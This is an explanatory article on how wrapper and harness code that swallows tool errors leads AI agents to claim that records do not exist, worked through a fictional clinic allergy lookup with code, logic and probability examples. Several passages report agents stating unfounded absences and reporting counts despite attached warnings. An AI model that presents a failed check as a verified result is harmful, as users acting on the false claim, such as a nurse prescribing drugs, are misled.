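# Silent error swallowing in AI agent pipelines: how a failed check becomes a false claim that nothing exists

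## How an agent learns what its tools did

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are pieces of software that look things up or take actions, such as querying a database, reading a file, or sending a message. The model only produces text, so it relies on tools for information about the current state of the world. Tools can fail, for example when a server stops answering, a password expires, or a file is unreadable. Silent error swallowing happens when code between the tool and the model detects such a failure and discards the error. The model then receives an empty or partial result with no sign of the error, and may report that something does not exist when the check for it actually failed.

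A fictional clinic will serve as the example throughout. A nurse asks the clinic's AI assistant whether patient 4471 has any recorded drug allergies. The assistant calls a tool that queries the clinic's records service, but the service is overloaded and does not respond in time. The assistant replies, "The patient has no known drug allergies." Because the lookup never finished, the assistant has no evidence about whether the patient has any.

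### The path of a tool call

To look something up, the model writes a structured request, other code carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation for the model to read. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a description of the tool and whatever comes back, but not the code inside the tool. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps: the application sends the model a question and a list of tools, the model responds with a tool call, the application executes it, the application sends the output to the model, and the model writes its answer or makes another call.

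The harness does the application's share of this work. Here, "harness" means the ordinary code around a model that runs its tool calls and passes the results back. This is close to the definition in Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, which is the code that runs the agent's tool calls. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, uses the word more broadly, for everything except the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes among a harness's jobs determining how observations return to the model and how the system recovers from failures. Whether a model ever reads about a failure is therefore a design decision that somebody made in code, perhaps without noticing.

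A wrapper, the code that turns an outside service into a tool the agent can call, sits between the harness and the records service. The clinic's records service is older than the assistant and uses its own request format, so the wrapper translates both the agent's requests and the service's replies.

The call begins with a small piece of structured text from the model:

```json
{"name": "get_allergies", "input": {"patient_id": "4471"}}
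```

The harness picks out the name and the patient number and starts the wrapper. The software company Red Hat describes on its blog how this step can fail when a harness built for one model's request format misses a request from another model, so the call never runs. In the clinic, the request gets through and the wrapper queries the records service. After ten seconds without a reply, the network library underneath the wrapper raises an exception.

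An exception is how a programming language breaks off an operation that cannot continue. A description of the failure passes outward through the surrounding code until a part with instructions for that kind of failure "catches" the exception. If no part does, the program usually halts. The description in this case reads "TimeoutError: records service did not respond within 10 s".

The wrapper catches the timeout error. Its author did not want one slow server to bring down the whole assistant, so they made the wrapper return an empty list, `[]`, if the lookup fails for any reason. The wrapper also returns `[]` for a patient with no allergies on file. The word "timeout" is lost in the wrapper before anything reaches the harness or the model.

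The table compares what crosses each boundary on the way back with what would have crossed it if the wrapper had let the exception propagate.

| Boundary | Wrapper swallows the timeout | Wrapper lets the timeout through |
|---|---|---|
| Records service to wrapper | No reply; the network library raises `TimeoutError` | No reply; the network library raises `TimeoutError` |
| Wrapper to harness | `[]` | `TimeoutError: records service did not respond within 10 s` |
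| Harness to model | Content `[]`, no error mark | The same timeout message, plus an error mark |
| Model to nurse | "The patient has no known drug allergies." | "I could not check the allergy record because the records service did not respond." |

If the author had written no error handling, the right-hand column could well have come about by itself. Suppose the clinic had built its tool with the official TypeScript kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to language models. According to the kit's documentation page, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the kit catches any exception that escapes from a tool's code, marks the result as an error and puts the exception's message where the model will read it. The clinic's wrapper has extra code that keeps exceptions from escaping, so the kit would have no message to pass on.

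A swallowed error is a failure that some code detects and then discards, so later steps receive no sign of it. Catching an exception is not itself a mistake, since a wrapper can catch a timeout, retry, and report the failure if the retry also fails. Logging the error doesn't change much. If the wrapper had logged "timeout" before returning its empty list, an engineer might find the line the next morning, after the nurse already had her answer.

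### Envelope, payload and signal

A tool's reply carries two kinds of information. The payload is the data, here the list of allergies, and the envelope records whether the call worked. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a field called `content` holds the payload, and a field called `is_error` can be set to true when the tool fails. Both fields are optional, so a reply containing only an identifier, with no data and no error mark, is valid. In OpenAI's guide, the result is typically a string in any format the developer chooses, which can include error codes, and the model interprets it. The string therefore shows whether the call worked only if the developer includes that information.

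The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is stricter, but only about errors that reach the envelope. Its specification page *Tools* (2026) distinguishes protocol errors, such as a request for a tool that does not exist, from tool execution errors, such as a failed call to an outside service. A timeout at the records service is a tool execution error. The specification recommends that the client, the harness's end of the connection, pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. It permits the client to pass on protocol errors but does not recommend it. These rules do not cover an error that the wrapper has already turned into data. MCP also lets a tool declare the format of its output, but checking the reply against that format would not catch the error, because an empty list satisfies a declaration that asks for a list.

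*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes signalled from unsignalled failures. The envelope reports a signalled failure, such as a timeout labelled as a timeout. An unsignalled failure arrives with a success-like status, but its content is null, empty, cut short or otherwise unusable. Other papers use "loud" and "silent", or "explicit" and "implicit", for roughly the same distinction.

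Their notation also makes plain what the model has to go on. Let *q* be the user's question, *s* the standing instructions that the developer gives the model, and *T* the set of available tools. The model chooses a tool *τ* and writes a call *c*; the tool returns a reply *z*; the model writes an answer *y*:

(*τ*, *c*) = M_call(*q*, *s*, *T*)

*z* = *τ*(*c*)

*y* = M_resp(*q*, *s*, *c*, *z*)

In their examples, *z* is the whole reply as the model reads it, including the status line. The records service does not appear in the last line, so it can influence the answer only through *z*.

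Take patient 4471 on two afternoons. On Monday the lookup succeeds and finds no allergies on file. On Tuesday it times out. The question, the instructions and the call are identical, and thanks to the wrapper *z* is `[]` both times. The model therefore has identical inputs on both days, and no improvement in its reasoning can separate them on the strength of that reply alone. A more cautious model could query a different tool, or decline to treat an empty list as an answer, but it would have to do the same on Monday, when the empty list was correct. (What an empty result does and does not establish is a question in its own right, and the next section takes it up.)

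The same problem can arise without a faulty wrapper, when the service itself misreads a request and reports success. Ye and Dang (2026) point out in *SilentProbe* that an agent querying an outside service cannot tell "no records match" from "the server did not understand part of the query", because both replies arrive with HTTP success code 200 and a readable body. Dip and colleagues describe a catalogue that ignores a misnamed filter and returns a count for the wrong query, also with a success code. The catalogue did not swallow an error, because no code detected one.

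*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) uses a broader definition of silent failure in its audit of ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific databases and programs that agents can call. It counts a call as a silent failure when the call appears successful, the returned information is insufficient for the task, and nothing adequately discloses the shortfall. This includes cases where a database never held the requested field. The definition is reasonable for auditing whole systems, but too broad for tracing what happened to a particular error.

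### Three cases that look the same to the user

The nurse reads "no known drug allergies", and the sentence is unfounded. At least three quite different histories could lie behind it.

The tool may have failed and its reply may have included the error. In that case, the model received the word "timeout" and an error mark but still wrote that the record was empty, and the fault lies with the model or its instructions. Models can do better than this. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a weather service is down, Claude receives the error message, and it tells the user that it couldn't retrieve the weather because the service is unavailable. This is a developer's illustration of intended behaviour and doesn't establish how often it occurs.

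Or the tool may have failed, and some code discarded the error before it reached the model. This happened in the allergy example above, where the model received only a pair of empty brackets.

The model can also make a mistake when the tool has worked. The service may return "penicillin, severe rash, 2019", and the wrapper and harness may pass it on intact, but the model then overlooks the entry or contradicts it. Singh and colleagues call this misreading of the wrapper's output an agent interpretation gap. They distinguish it from wrapper gaps, where the wrapper leaves out a field or function that the service offers. Sethi and colleagues also distinguish their subject from research on models that override a successful tool result because it conflicts with something they memorised in training.

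Someone investigating the clinic's wrong answer can usually tell these apart by reading the exact text that the model received. If that text contains the timeout, the code worked correctly. If it contains the penicillin entry, both the code and the service worked correctly. If it contains `[]`, the investigator needs to check the wrapper and the service's records from that afternoon. The user's copy of the conversation isn't enough, because it shows only the final sentence.

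Real systems can mix these histories. In the experiments of Dip and colleagues, a check outside the model detected that a count was unreliable and restored the lost signal by attaching a warning, but agents often reported the count anyway. Passing a failure on to the model therefore doesn't guarantee an honest answer, but without that signal the model receives only an empty list and can't report that anything failed.

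The main subject here is silent error swallowing, the history in which the code drops the failure. The other two histories are useful for comparison, and because people often think the model made something up when a wrapper dropped the error.

### What an agent adds to an old fault

Ordinary programs swallow errors too. If the same wrapper sat behind the clinic's older records screen, a timeout would produce an empty panel headed "Allergies". This is bad design, and a hurried nurse could misread it, but the panel contains no statement that the patient has no allergies. A nurse who has just watched the page hang for ten seconds also has some reason to refresh it.

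The agent writes "No known drug allergies," the same words it would use after a successful lookup. The sentence does not mention the ten-second wait or the empty brackets, and anyone in a clinic would read it as the result of a check.

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, a study of one personal-assistant system in daily use, Wu (2026) calls this becoming "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into coherent but false output. In one incident, a logging bug stored a web error page in a cache of material for a digest. The model writing the digest found error text in place of news and produced an industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent it to the user as a routine update. In the clinic's case the error vanished, whereas here its text reached the model, but as source material rather than as notice of a failure.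 The result was similar, a confident report with no basis in fact. Wu operates the system and classified the incidents with an AI collaborator, and nobody independently checked the classification, so the study is better evidence that this happens than of how common it is elsewhere.

A person or another program then acts on the agent's statement. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) argues that a silent fabrication leaves no room for the later recovery that an honest report of unavailable data would allow, because it looks like success to whoever uses it next. If the clinic's assistant had reported that it could not reach the records, the nurse could have asked the patient or tried again in five minutes, but "no known drug allergies" gives her no reason to do either.

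Often no person reads the intermediate answer. Red Hat's engineers point out that nobody checks each tool call before the next step begins, and that doing without such checks is much of the reason for having an agent. The clinic might run a second agent that drafts prescriptions from the first one's notes. That agent would receive an ordinary English sentence about patient 4471's allergies and would not see the empty brackets.

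## Present, absent and unknown

A lookup of patient 4471's allergies can find an entry, finish without finding one, or stop before it has looked everywhere. The clinic's wrapper doesn't distinguish between the last two outcomes.

A *verified absence* is a negative result from a check that ran to the end over a stated scope. The scope specifies the database, the records in it, and the time up to which they were checked. *Unknown* is the result of a check that did not run, did not finish, or covered only part of its scope. A *false absence* is a claim that something does not exist, made when the check's actual result was unknown, even if the claim happens to be true. If patient 4471 turns out to have no allergies, Tuesday's "no known drug allergies" was still a false absence, because the assistant would have written the same sentence about a patient with a severe penicillin reaction.

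A verified absence holds only within the scope of the search. *"Not found" is not "does not exist"* (2026), a blog post about searches by AI agents, illustrates this with a file of four invented chat messages. A search for "alpha" in channel CH01 on 3 January correctly returns nothing, since the only message there that day contains "beta". The program has read the whole file, and the same filters find the "beta" message, so none of the four messages matches, but a message outside the file still could.

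### Hard cases

Suppose the assistant queries the clinic's training database, a practice copy full of invented patients. The search completes and finds no allergies for patient 4471. This is a verified absence from the training database, but the nurse wasn't asking about that database, so the answer to her question is still unknown. tianpan.co's *No Results Is Not Absence* (2026) gives a more ordinary example, in which an agent searches a company's current support tickets for one that staff archived last quarter.

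Permissions make it harder to tell absent from unknown. Suppose the nurse's login doesn't give her access to psychiatric records, and the service omits those rows without notice. If the search finds no allergies, none are recorded in the rows she can see, but whether any are recorded elsewhere in the patient's file is unknown. Such filters are working as designed, as tianpan.co notes, but the assistant can't tell that anything was removed. Reporting "one hidden record" might itself reveal that the patient has been in psychiatric care. The assistant can avoid both a false claim of absence and a disclosure by saying "I found no allergies in the records you have access to," which is true whether or not anything is hidden.

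A search of a stale copy misses anything entered since the copy was made. If the assistant searches last night's copy of the records and a doctor entered a penicillin reaction at nine this morning, the assistant can conclude only that no reaction was on record as of last night. That would be good enough for a date of birth, but not for an allergy that someone may have discovered today.

A search that stops at its first page can show that something is present, but it can't show that it is absent, even within the search's own scope. Suppose the patient has 120 notes, the service returns 50 at a time, and the assistant reads only the first 50. If one of them mentions penicillin, the assistant can stop there, since the other 70 can't change that. If none does, it still doesn't know whether the other 70 do.

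The definition comes under most strain when a query runs to the end but asks for the wrong thing. In an incident that the same blog post recounts, a user asked an agent to verify an event. The agent searched a chat workspace, got no results and replied that the event had never happened, although it had. One of its queries put a person's display name into a filter that expected an ID, and the service returned an empty result where it should have returned an error. The output of another query had overflowed into a file that the agent never opened. One might call the first query complete, since it scanned everything it was supposed to scan. But no message could have matched that filter, so the check that the user wanted never took place, and the result was unknown. (The agent had even run a test query to make sure the search worked, but the test left out the broken filter.)

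### When "not found" may be read as "false"

People treat "not found" as "false" all the time, often correctly. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the classic account of when they may. His example is an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If it contains no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, one concludes that the flight doesn't connect them. Reiter named this the *closed-world assumption*. Wherever the database DB does not prove a basic fact P, one assumes that P is false. In symbols, one adds to DB the set

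{ ¬P : DB ⊬ P }

where ⊬ means "does not prove" and ¬ means "not". Under the *open-world assumption*, by contrast, a fact that the database neither proves nor refutes stays unknown.

A small example of Reiter's shows how closed-world and open-world answers differ. A database lists four teachers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and records that *a* and *b* teach student B. The closed-world answer to who does not teach B is *c* and *d*. The open-world answer is nobody, because no entry states that *c* or *d* doesn't teach B. Listing all such negative facts would be hopeless in most fields, since they vastly outnumber the positive ones, so designers leave them out and treat a missing entry as "no". *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, applies the same convention to electrical switches, taking a switch to be down if nothing mentions its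 position.

Reiter states that the convention presumes total knowledge of the field in question. He thought most applications met that condition. An airline's timetable meets it almost by definition, because the airline decides which flights exist. The clinic can't presume the same of its allergy list, because perhaps nobody ever asked the patient. Even Monday's successful lookup therefore supports only "no allergies on file". The clinic could do better by having staff enter "asked, none reported" as a separate record, which would store the negative fact explicitly.

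Reiter also found that the assumption can contradict the database itself. Suppose a note reads "allergic to penicillin or ibuprofen, patient can't remember which". The database doesn't prove either allergy, so one assumes both are false, which contradicts the note. He proved that this can't happen in a consistent *Horn* database, in which no statement offers a choice between several positive facts. A plain list of allergies meets this condition, but a doctor's free-text notes often don't.

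A negative answer needs a complete search as well as complete data. The standard source on search is Clark's *Negation as Failure* (1978). Clark's rule lets a program infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. A proof fails, in Clark's sense, when the program has worked through the attempt without reaching P. A timeout cuts the attempt short, so the rule permits no conclusion from it. Clark also showed that every negation the rule yields follows from the "completed database", which takes the stated facts and rules as the full definition of each relation.

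The `[]` that the clinic's wrapper returns after a timeout meets neither condition.

Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model that most databases use, marked missing values with *nulls* and added a third truth value for statements that depend on them. If patient 4471's allergy field held a null, a reader would at least know that the information was missing, whereas an empty list looks like a record of no allergies. In *Closed World Databases Opened Through Null Values*, Gottlob and Zicari (1988) built on this by letting a designer keep the closed-world assumption for most of a database and use nulls to declare particular fields, parts of tables or whole tables open. A clinic could then read a missing appointment as "no appointment" and a missing allergy as "unknown".

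Nulls are ambiguous too. *The Meaning of Null in Databases and Programming Languages* argues that a null can arise for far too many reasons for a language to capture. Codd later proposed two kinds of null, which would have required four truth values, but according to the same text nobody implemented the idea, largely because of its complexity. Returning null from a wrapper after a timeout would be better than returning `[]`, but the model might still treat the null as a field nobody had filled in.

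### Combining several sources

Agents often check more than one place. Suppose the assistant queries the clinic's records service, the pharmacy's system and an archive of referral letters. The records service finishes and finds no entry, the pharmacy times out, and the search of the letters is still running. If a letter mentions a penicillin allergy, the allergy is present, whatever the pharmacy's system contains. If the search of the letters finishes and finds nothing, the answer is unknown, because the pharmacy may hold the only entry.

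The general rule has three parts:

- any hit means present;
- complete and empty results from all sources mean absent;
- anything else means unknown.

For two sources A and B, this gives nine cases.

| | B: present | B: absent | B: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: present** | present | present | present |
| **A: absent** | present | absent | unknown |
| **A: unknown** | present | unknown | unknown |

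An easy way to compute it is to rank the outcomes as absent < unknown < present and take the highest.

This is the table for "or" in a logic that the mathematician Stephen Kleene set out in *Introduction to Metamathematics* (1952). Kleene was studying computations that may never finish, so a statement could be true, false or undefined. He also allowed "undefined" to be read as "unknown", meaning that the statement may be true or false but we lack the information to tell. His definition of "there exists" extends the table to any number of sources. The statement is true if at least one instance is true, false if every instance is false, and undefined otherwise.

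Kleene also described a weaker version of "or", in which one undefined part makes the whole undefined. The Open Logic Project's *Kleene logics* (2026) explains the difference in terms of order. A procedure that evaluates one part and then the other gets stuck if either never finishes, while a procedure that evaluates both at once can stop as soon as one comes out true. A harness can likewise query its sources in sequence or all at once. If it queries the pharmacy first and gives up when that query hangs, it never reaches the letter that records the patient's penicillin allergy, and the allergy goes unreported.

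Under the rule, a source that could hold the record but that the agent didn't query counts as unknown, not absent. Otherwise an agent could report a verified absence by searching fewer places. The rule also treats every hit as genuine. A hit may belong to another patient with the same name, but a person can open the entry and check.

Connected sources cause a subtler problem. Suppose the main records service times out while an exact, up-to-the-second copy of it returns a complete and empty result. The copy has settled the question, but the table still gives "unknown" because it uses only the separate values and ignores any link between them. For the same reason, neither of Kleene's logics has a statement that is always true, as the Open Logic Project proves. Even "the patient has an allergy on file or has none" comes out unknown after a timeout. Reiter also complained in the 1980s that attempts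 to define coherent truth tables for databases with nulls typically fail. When combining lookups, a simple fix is to count an exact copy and its original as one source.

### How much an empty result proves

Logicians call the step from "nobody has found any" to "there is none" the *argument from ignorance*. Textbooks have presented it as a fallacy since John Locke, yet scientists draw conclusions from negative results every day (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005). *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) resolves this conflict by treating the argument as probabilistic. On this account, some versions are legitimate, and the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

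One version is stronger than another if the silence would have been less likely had the thing existed. A reference letter that praises a candidate only for being punctual and polite counts against him, because a referee with better things to report would have reported them. Hahn and colleagues have modelled this effect, known as being "damned by faint praise", with a version of Bayes' theorem that accounts for missing information.

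For a tool call, three quantities are enough:

- *p*, the probability before the search that the record exists;
- *r*, the probability that a working search finds it if it exists;
- *f*, the probability that the search fails unseen if the record exists.

If the record exists, an empty result can come about in two ways. The search fails, with probability *f*, or it works and misses the record, with probability (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*). A working search might miss an entry because somebody filed it under a maiden name. If the record doesn't exist, the result is empty whether the search works or fails, assuming that the tool never invents records. Bayes' theorem then gives:

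P(exists | empty) = *p*[(1 − *f*)(1 − *r*) + *f*] / ( *p*[(1 − *f*)(1 − *r*) + *f*] + 1 − *p* )

Take *p* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.95. These are illustrative values, not measurements from any clinic.

| Unseen failure rate *f* when the record exists | Chance that the record exists after an empty result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 18.4% |
| 1 | 30% |

The top row shows a verified absence, which still isn't certain because a working search can miss things. In the bottom row, the tool always fails when there is something to find, so the user learns nothing from the search.

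tianpan.co argues that an agent should by default regard an empty retrieval as weak evidence that something doesn't exist. As a default that seems sensible, but the table shows how much depends on *f*. With no unseen failures, an empty result divides the odds that the record exists by 20, which is strong evidence by most standards. At *f* = 0.5 it divides them by a little under 2.

The share of empty results that are wrong depends on which searches fail as well as how many. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 300 have an allergy on file and 150 lookups fail unseen, a rate of 15%. If the failures fall evenly, 45 of them hit patients with an allergy. Working searches miss about 13 more, so about 58 of the 758 empty results are wrong, or 7.6%. If all 150 failures hit patients with an allergy, *f* is 0.5 and 157 or 158 of about 858 empty results are wrong, or 18.4%. If all 150 hit patients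 with nothing on file, the share goes back to 2.1%, because `[]` is the correct answer for every one of them.

Failures are likely to fall more often on lookups for entries that exist, which is the more harmful pattern. A long record takes longer to load, so it times out more often than a short one. Permission filters, stale copies and results cut off after the first page can hide only entries that exist. An engineer who sees on a dashboard that 15% of lookups fail, and assumes the failures are evenly spread, could underestimate the share of negative results that are wrong by more than half.

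In the even case, 758 of the same 1,000 patients had empty results. With the error messages intact, the nurse could have separated the 150 patients whose searches failed, who each had a 30% chance of an allergy, from the 608 whose searches finished, who each had a 2.1% chance. The nurse would then have known which patients to ask. Because the wrapper swallowed the errors, the best available estimate is 7.6% for all 758.

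### Why a more capable model cannot recover the difference

In full, the argument that a better model can't tell Monday's finished lookup from Tuesday's timeout runs:

1. The model's answer depends only on the text it receives, apart from random choices in how it generates words.
2. That text is the same on both days, down to the reply `[]`.
3. So the probability that the model answers "no allergies on file" is the same on both days. Call it *a*.
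4. That answer is correct and supported on Monday. On Tuesday it is a false absence.

The model therefore gives a false absence on Tuesday with probability *a* and withholds a correct answer on Monday with probability 1 − *a*. These probabilities always add up to 1, so training that makes one error less likely makes the other more likely. None of the premises depends on the model's capability. A perfectly calibrated model that somehow knew *f* to be 0.5 would put the chance of an allergy at 18.4% on both days. That figure would be right on average, but the nurse couldn't tell from it that Tuesday was the day to worry.

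Kleene reasoned in much the same way about his tables. If a procedure reaches a result while one of its inputs is unknown, the result can't have depended on that input, so it would be the same whether the input was true or false.

The conclusion depends on premise 2, and the serious objections all attack it. For instance, Tuesday's call took ten seconds, while Monday's perhaps took half a second, so the model might use the delay to tell them apart. The delay reaches the model only if the harness writes times into the conversation. If it does, the two inputs differ and the argument no longer applies. The delay would still be an imperfect clue, since a busy server may be slow and still answer correctly, and a server that refuses a connection fails immediately.

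Other parts of the conversation may also differ between the days. On Tuesday an earlier call might have returned an explicit error, or an empty list for a patient whom the nurse knows to be allergic to latex. Capability matters here, because a capable model would have good reason to suspect the tool, while a weaker one might overlook these signs. A coding agent might even read the wrapper's source code and discover that `[]` can mean two things, but it still wouldn't know which had happened this time.

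Prior knowledge works differently, because it changes *p*. Suppose the nurse mentions that the patient wears an allergy bracelet, which raises *p* to 0.9. With *r* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.1, an empty result leaves a 57% chance that the entry exists, so a good model should treat the empty list as unreliable. But it should do the same on Monday if the nurse mentions the bracelet then too. Knowledge about the patient makes the answer more cautious, but it doesn't show whether the lookup ran.

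The best reply to the argument is that the agent can query again, and a different result gives it different text to work from. How much this helps depends on why the first call failed. Take *f* = 0.5 again, with *p* back at 0.3, and suppose the agent repeats the query and gets a second empty list. If each attempt fails independently, the chance that the record exists drops from 18.4% to 11.0%. If one outage covers both attempts, the chance stays at 18.4%, even though the agent now has a second empty list to cite. Querying the pharmacy's own system would be more useful, because an overloaded records service doesn't affect it.

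## How code turns an error into an empty result

The clinic's wrapper lost its timeout in two lines of ordinary code. Several other common habits have the same effect.

### Catch-all handlers

The clinic's wrapper might look like this in the programming language Python:

```python
def get_allergies(patient_id):
    try:
        return records.query(patient_id)["allergies"]
    except Exception:
        return []
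```

Python runs the line under `try` and, if it raises an exception, jumps to the line under `except`. The programmer was thinking of slow servers, but `Exception` covers nearly everything that can go wrong in a running program, so an expired password or a wrong field name also produces `[]`. If the service calls the field `allergy_list`, the lookup of `"allergies"` fails, and the wrapper returns an empty list for every patient in the clinic even when the service is working.

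A safer version catches only the failure that the author knows how to deal with:

```python
def get_allergies(patient_id):
    try:
        reply = records.query(patient_id)
    except TimeoutError:
        reply = records.query(patient_id)  # one retry
    return reply["allergies"]
```

If the retry fails too, its exception leaves the function and the harness can pass it on. The wrong field name now causes an error the first time the code runs.

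A default number or a success message can hide a failure just as an empty list can. A post on the forum LessWrong, *beware llms pathological guardrailing*, shows a function that reads a number from a database and returns 0 if the query fails. Its callers can't tell a stored 0 from a broken connection, which could be disastrous if the number is a price. If a tool counts things, such as a patient's recorded allergies, returning 0 after an error amounts to reporting that there are none. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), which presents a scanner for code that conceals its own failures, gives an example in which the handler returns `{"status": "ok"}` after a failed save, so the false statement is in the response's status rather than its data.

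### Defaults for missing fields

Code can also lose a failure without any `except`:

```python
allergies = reply.get("allergies", [])
```

In Python, `reply.get("allergies", [])` returns the `allergies` field, or an empty list if the field is missing. Suppose the assistant's session has expired and the service returns `{"error": "session expired"}`. That reply has no `allergies` field, so the result is an empty list. No exception occurs, and an engineer who searches the code for careless exception handlers won't find this line. Writing `reply["allergies"]` instead would raise an error.

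A common variant, `reply.get("allergies") or []`, also turns a null into an empty list. If the clinic used null to mean "nobody has asked this patient", this line would give that patient the same empty list as a patient with no allergies.

Some services omit a field when it would be empty, and then the default is correct. A programmer can confirm this by reading the service's documentation or querying a patient known to have no allergies. The LessWrong post's advice therefore covers only defaults for fields that should always exist.

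### Parallel searches

An assistant that checks the records service, the pharmacy and the referral letters will often query all three at once:

```python
results = await asyncio.gather(
    ask_records(), ask_pharmacy(), ask_letters(),
    return_exceptions=True)

entries = []
for r in results:
    if not isinstance(r, Exception):
        entries.extend(r)
```

With `return_exceptions=True`, Python puts the exception from a failed request into the list of results, where the data would have been. This is sensible because the assistant doesn't lose the other two replies when one request fails, and the list still contains the error. The loop then skips the exceptions. `entries` is therefore `[]` if the pharmacy times out and the other sources find nothing, or if all three time out, although the correct outcome in both cases is unknown.

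The loss is harder to notice when another source returns a result. Suppose a letter mentions a penicillin allergy and the pharmacy has a note about an ibuprofen allergy, but the pharmacy query times out. The merged list contains only penicillin. That is enough to show that the patient has an allergy, but anyone using the list to decide which drugs to avoid would miss ibuprofen, because nothing about the list looks incomplete.

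The names of the failed sources are still available before the merge, and one more statement would keep them:

```python
names = ["records", "pharmacy", "letters"]
not_checked = [n for n, r in zip(names, results)
               if isinstance(r, Exception)]
```

### Errors inside successful replies

Web services put a three-digit status code on every reply. Code 200 means the request succeeded, and codes in the 400s mean something was wrong with it. Code 429, "Too Many Requests", means the client has exceeded its rate limit. But some services send 200 even when a request fails, and describe the error in the body of the reply.

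Agrawal, in *AI Agent Testing*, describes such a case from StackOne, a company that supplies connectors between AI agents and business software. One provider put a 429 error in the body while the status code stayed at 200. The rate-limit error was visible in the raw logs, but by the time the reply reached the agent, the software in between had reduced it to this:

```json
{
  "status": 200,
  "data": null
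}
```

The agent concluded that no records existed and went on to its next step instead of waiting and trying again, the normal response to a rate limit. This is a vendor's anecdote. Agrawal doesn't name the provider and gives no counts to support the claim that such failures were the most common in StackOne's tests.

The mechanism is easy to reproduce, though. Suppose the provider's body was `{"error": {"code": 429}}` and the wrapper contained these lines:

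```python
response = requests.get(url)
response.raise_for_status()
body = response.json()
return {"status": response.status_code, "data": body.get("data")}
```

The second line raises an exception for any status code that signals an error. Most services report failure through the status code, and the code checks nowhere else. The last line tries to read a `data` field, which is missing, and returns null. *When Tools Lie*, from the same blog as *No Results Is Not Absence*, calls this a "schema-shaped error" and attributes it to wrappers written to expect errors only as 400-range codes.

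Agrawal also describes a tool for creating training-course records. Its reply had status 200 and a body that read `createdRecords: 0`, `Result: "Failed"` and `Reason: "MaterialType missing"`. A wrapper that passed on the whole body would have let the model read "Failed". The agent could then have told the user that the record didn't exist, though it couldn't have repaired the call, because the tool's declared format had no MaterialType field.

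Using a stricter protocol doesn't prevent the problem. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) has a category for faults that arise after a tool finishes but before its result reaches the client, including cases where the server returns a success response even though the tool failed.

### Old data without a date

When a service is down, a wrapper can fall back on a cache, a stored copy of earlier replies:

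```python
def get_allergies(patient_id):
    try:
        fresh = records.query(patient_id)["allergies"]
        cache[patient_id] = fresh
        return fresh
    except TimeoutError:
        return cache.get(patient_id, [])
```

The handler is narrow, and an old answer is often better than none. But the function returns old and new answers in the same form. If the service times out today and the last successful lookup was in March, the assistant receives March's list as if it were today's. If the patient has never been in the cache, the default in the last line produces `[]`, and the wrapper is back where it started. A labelled reply would keep the useful part of the fallback:

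| | Reply after a timeout |
|---|---|
| Without a label | `{"allergies": []}` |
| With a label | `{"allergies": [], "source": "cache", "as_of": "2026-03-02", "live_lookup": "timed out"}` |

A cache can also make a swallowed error outlast the fault that caused it. Suppose a programmer puts a 24-hour cache in front of the catch-all wrapper. The service goes down for ten minutes, the wrapper returns `[]` for a query about patient 4471, and the cache stores it. Anyone who asks about that patient over the next 24 hours gets the empty list, even after the service recovers. Repeating the query would otherwise be the agent's best chance of discovering the failure, but it now returns the same stored answer.

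A reviewer could inspect the cache alone and find nothing wrong, since it is meant to store whatever it receives. Wu found that this was typical of the longest-lived silent failures in eight weeks of incident reports from the personal-assistant system. They persisted in the interactions between simple, correct parts rather than in complex code.

### A file search, step by step

Agents that write software often run commands in a shell, the text interface to a computer's operating system. One of the most common is `grep`, which prints the lines of a file that contain a given word. When `grep` finishes, it returns a number called an exit status. According to the manual for GNU's version of `grep`, the status is normally 0 if the search selected a line, 1 if it selected none, and 2 if an error occurred.

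Suppose the clinic keeps a text file of notes for each patient, and the assistant searches three of these files for "penicillin". The lines that start with `$` are commands, and `echo $?` prints the exit status of the previous command.

```
$ grep penicillin notes/4470.txt
2019-03-14 penicillin, severe rash
$ echo $?
0

$ grep penicillin notes/4472.txt
$ echo $?
1

$ grep penicillin notes/4471.txt
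grep: notes/4471.txt: Permission denied
$ echo $?
2
```

Patient 4470 has an entry. The search of 4472's file ran to the end and found nothing, which confirms that the file does not contain the spelling searched for. The assistant does not have permission to read 4471's file, so whether it mentions penicillin is unknown.

Now suppose the assistant adds two common fragments to the command:

```
$ grep penicillin notes/4471.txt 2>/dev/null || true
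$ echo $?
0
```

Programs send error messages through a separate channel from their results, and `2>/dev/null` discards those messages. If the preceding command exits with a non-zero status, `|| true` runs `true`, which does nothing and exits with 0. With both fragments added, the command returns no text and a status of 0 for both the unreadable file and 4472's file. The table shows what each fragment removes.

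| Command | 4472: readable, no match | 4471: unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| `grep` alone | no text, status 1 | error message, status 2 |
| with `2>/dev/null` | no text, status 1 | no text, status 2 |
| with `\|\| true` | no text, status 0 | error message, status 0 |
| with both | no text, status 0 | no text, status 0 |

Either fragment alone leaves a trace of the failure, as long as the harness shows the model both the error messages and the exit status. When both fragments are used, the two files look the same to the model.

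Each fragment has a legitimate use. Someone who searches a whole disk gets hundreds of "Permission denied" lines about system files and wants to hide them. `grep` has an option for this, `-s`, which suppresses messages about nonexistent or unreadable files, according to Debian's manual page. Many scripts begin with `set -e`, which stops the script at the first command with a non-zero status. `grep` exits with 1 when it finds nothing, so a valid negative result would stop the script. Adding `|| true` prevents that, but it also lets the script continue after a real error.

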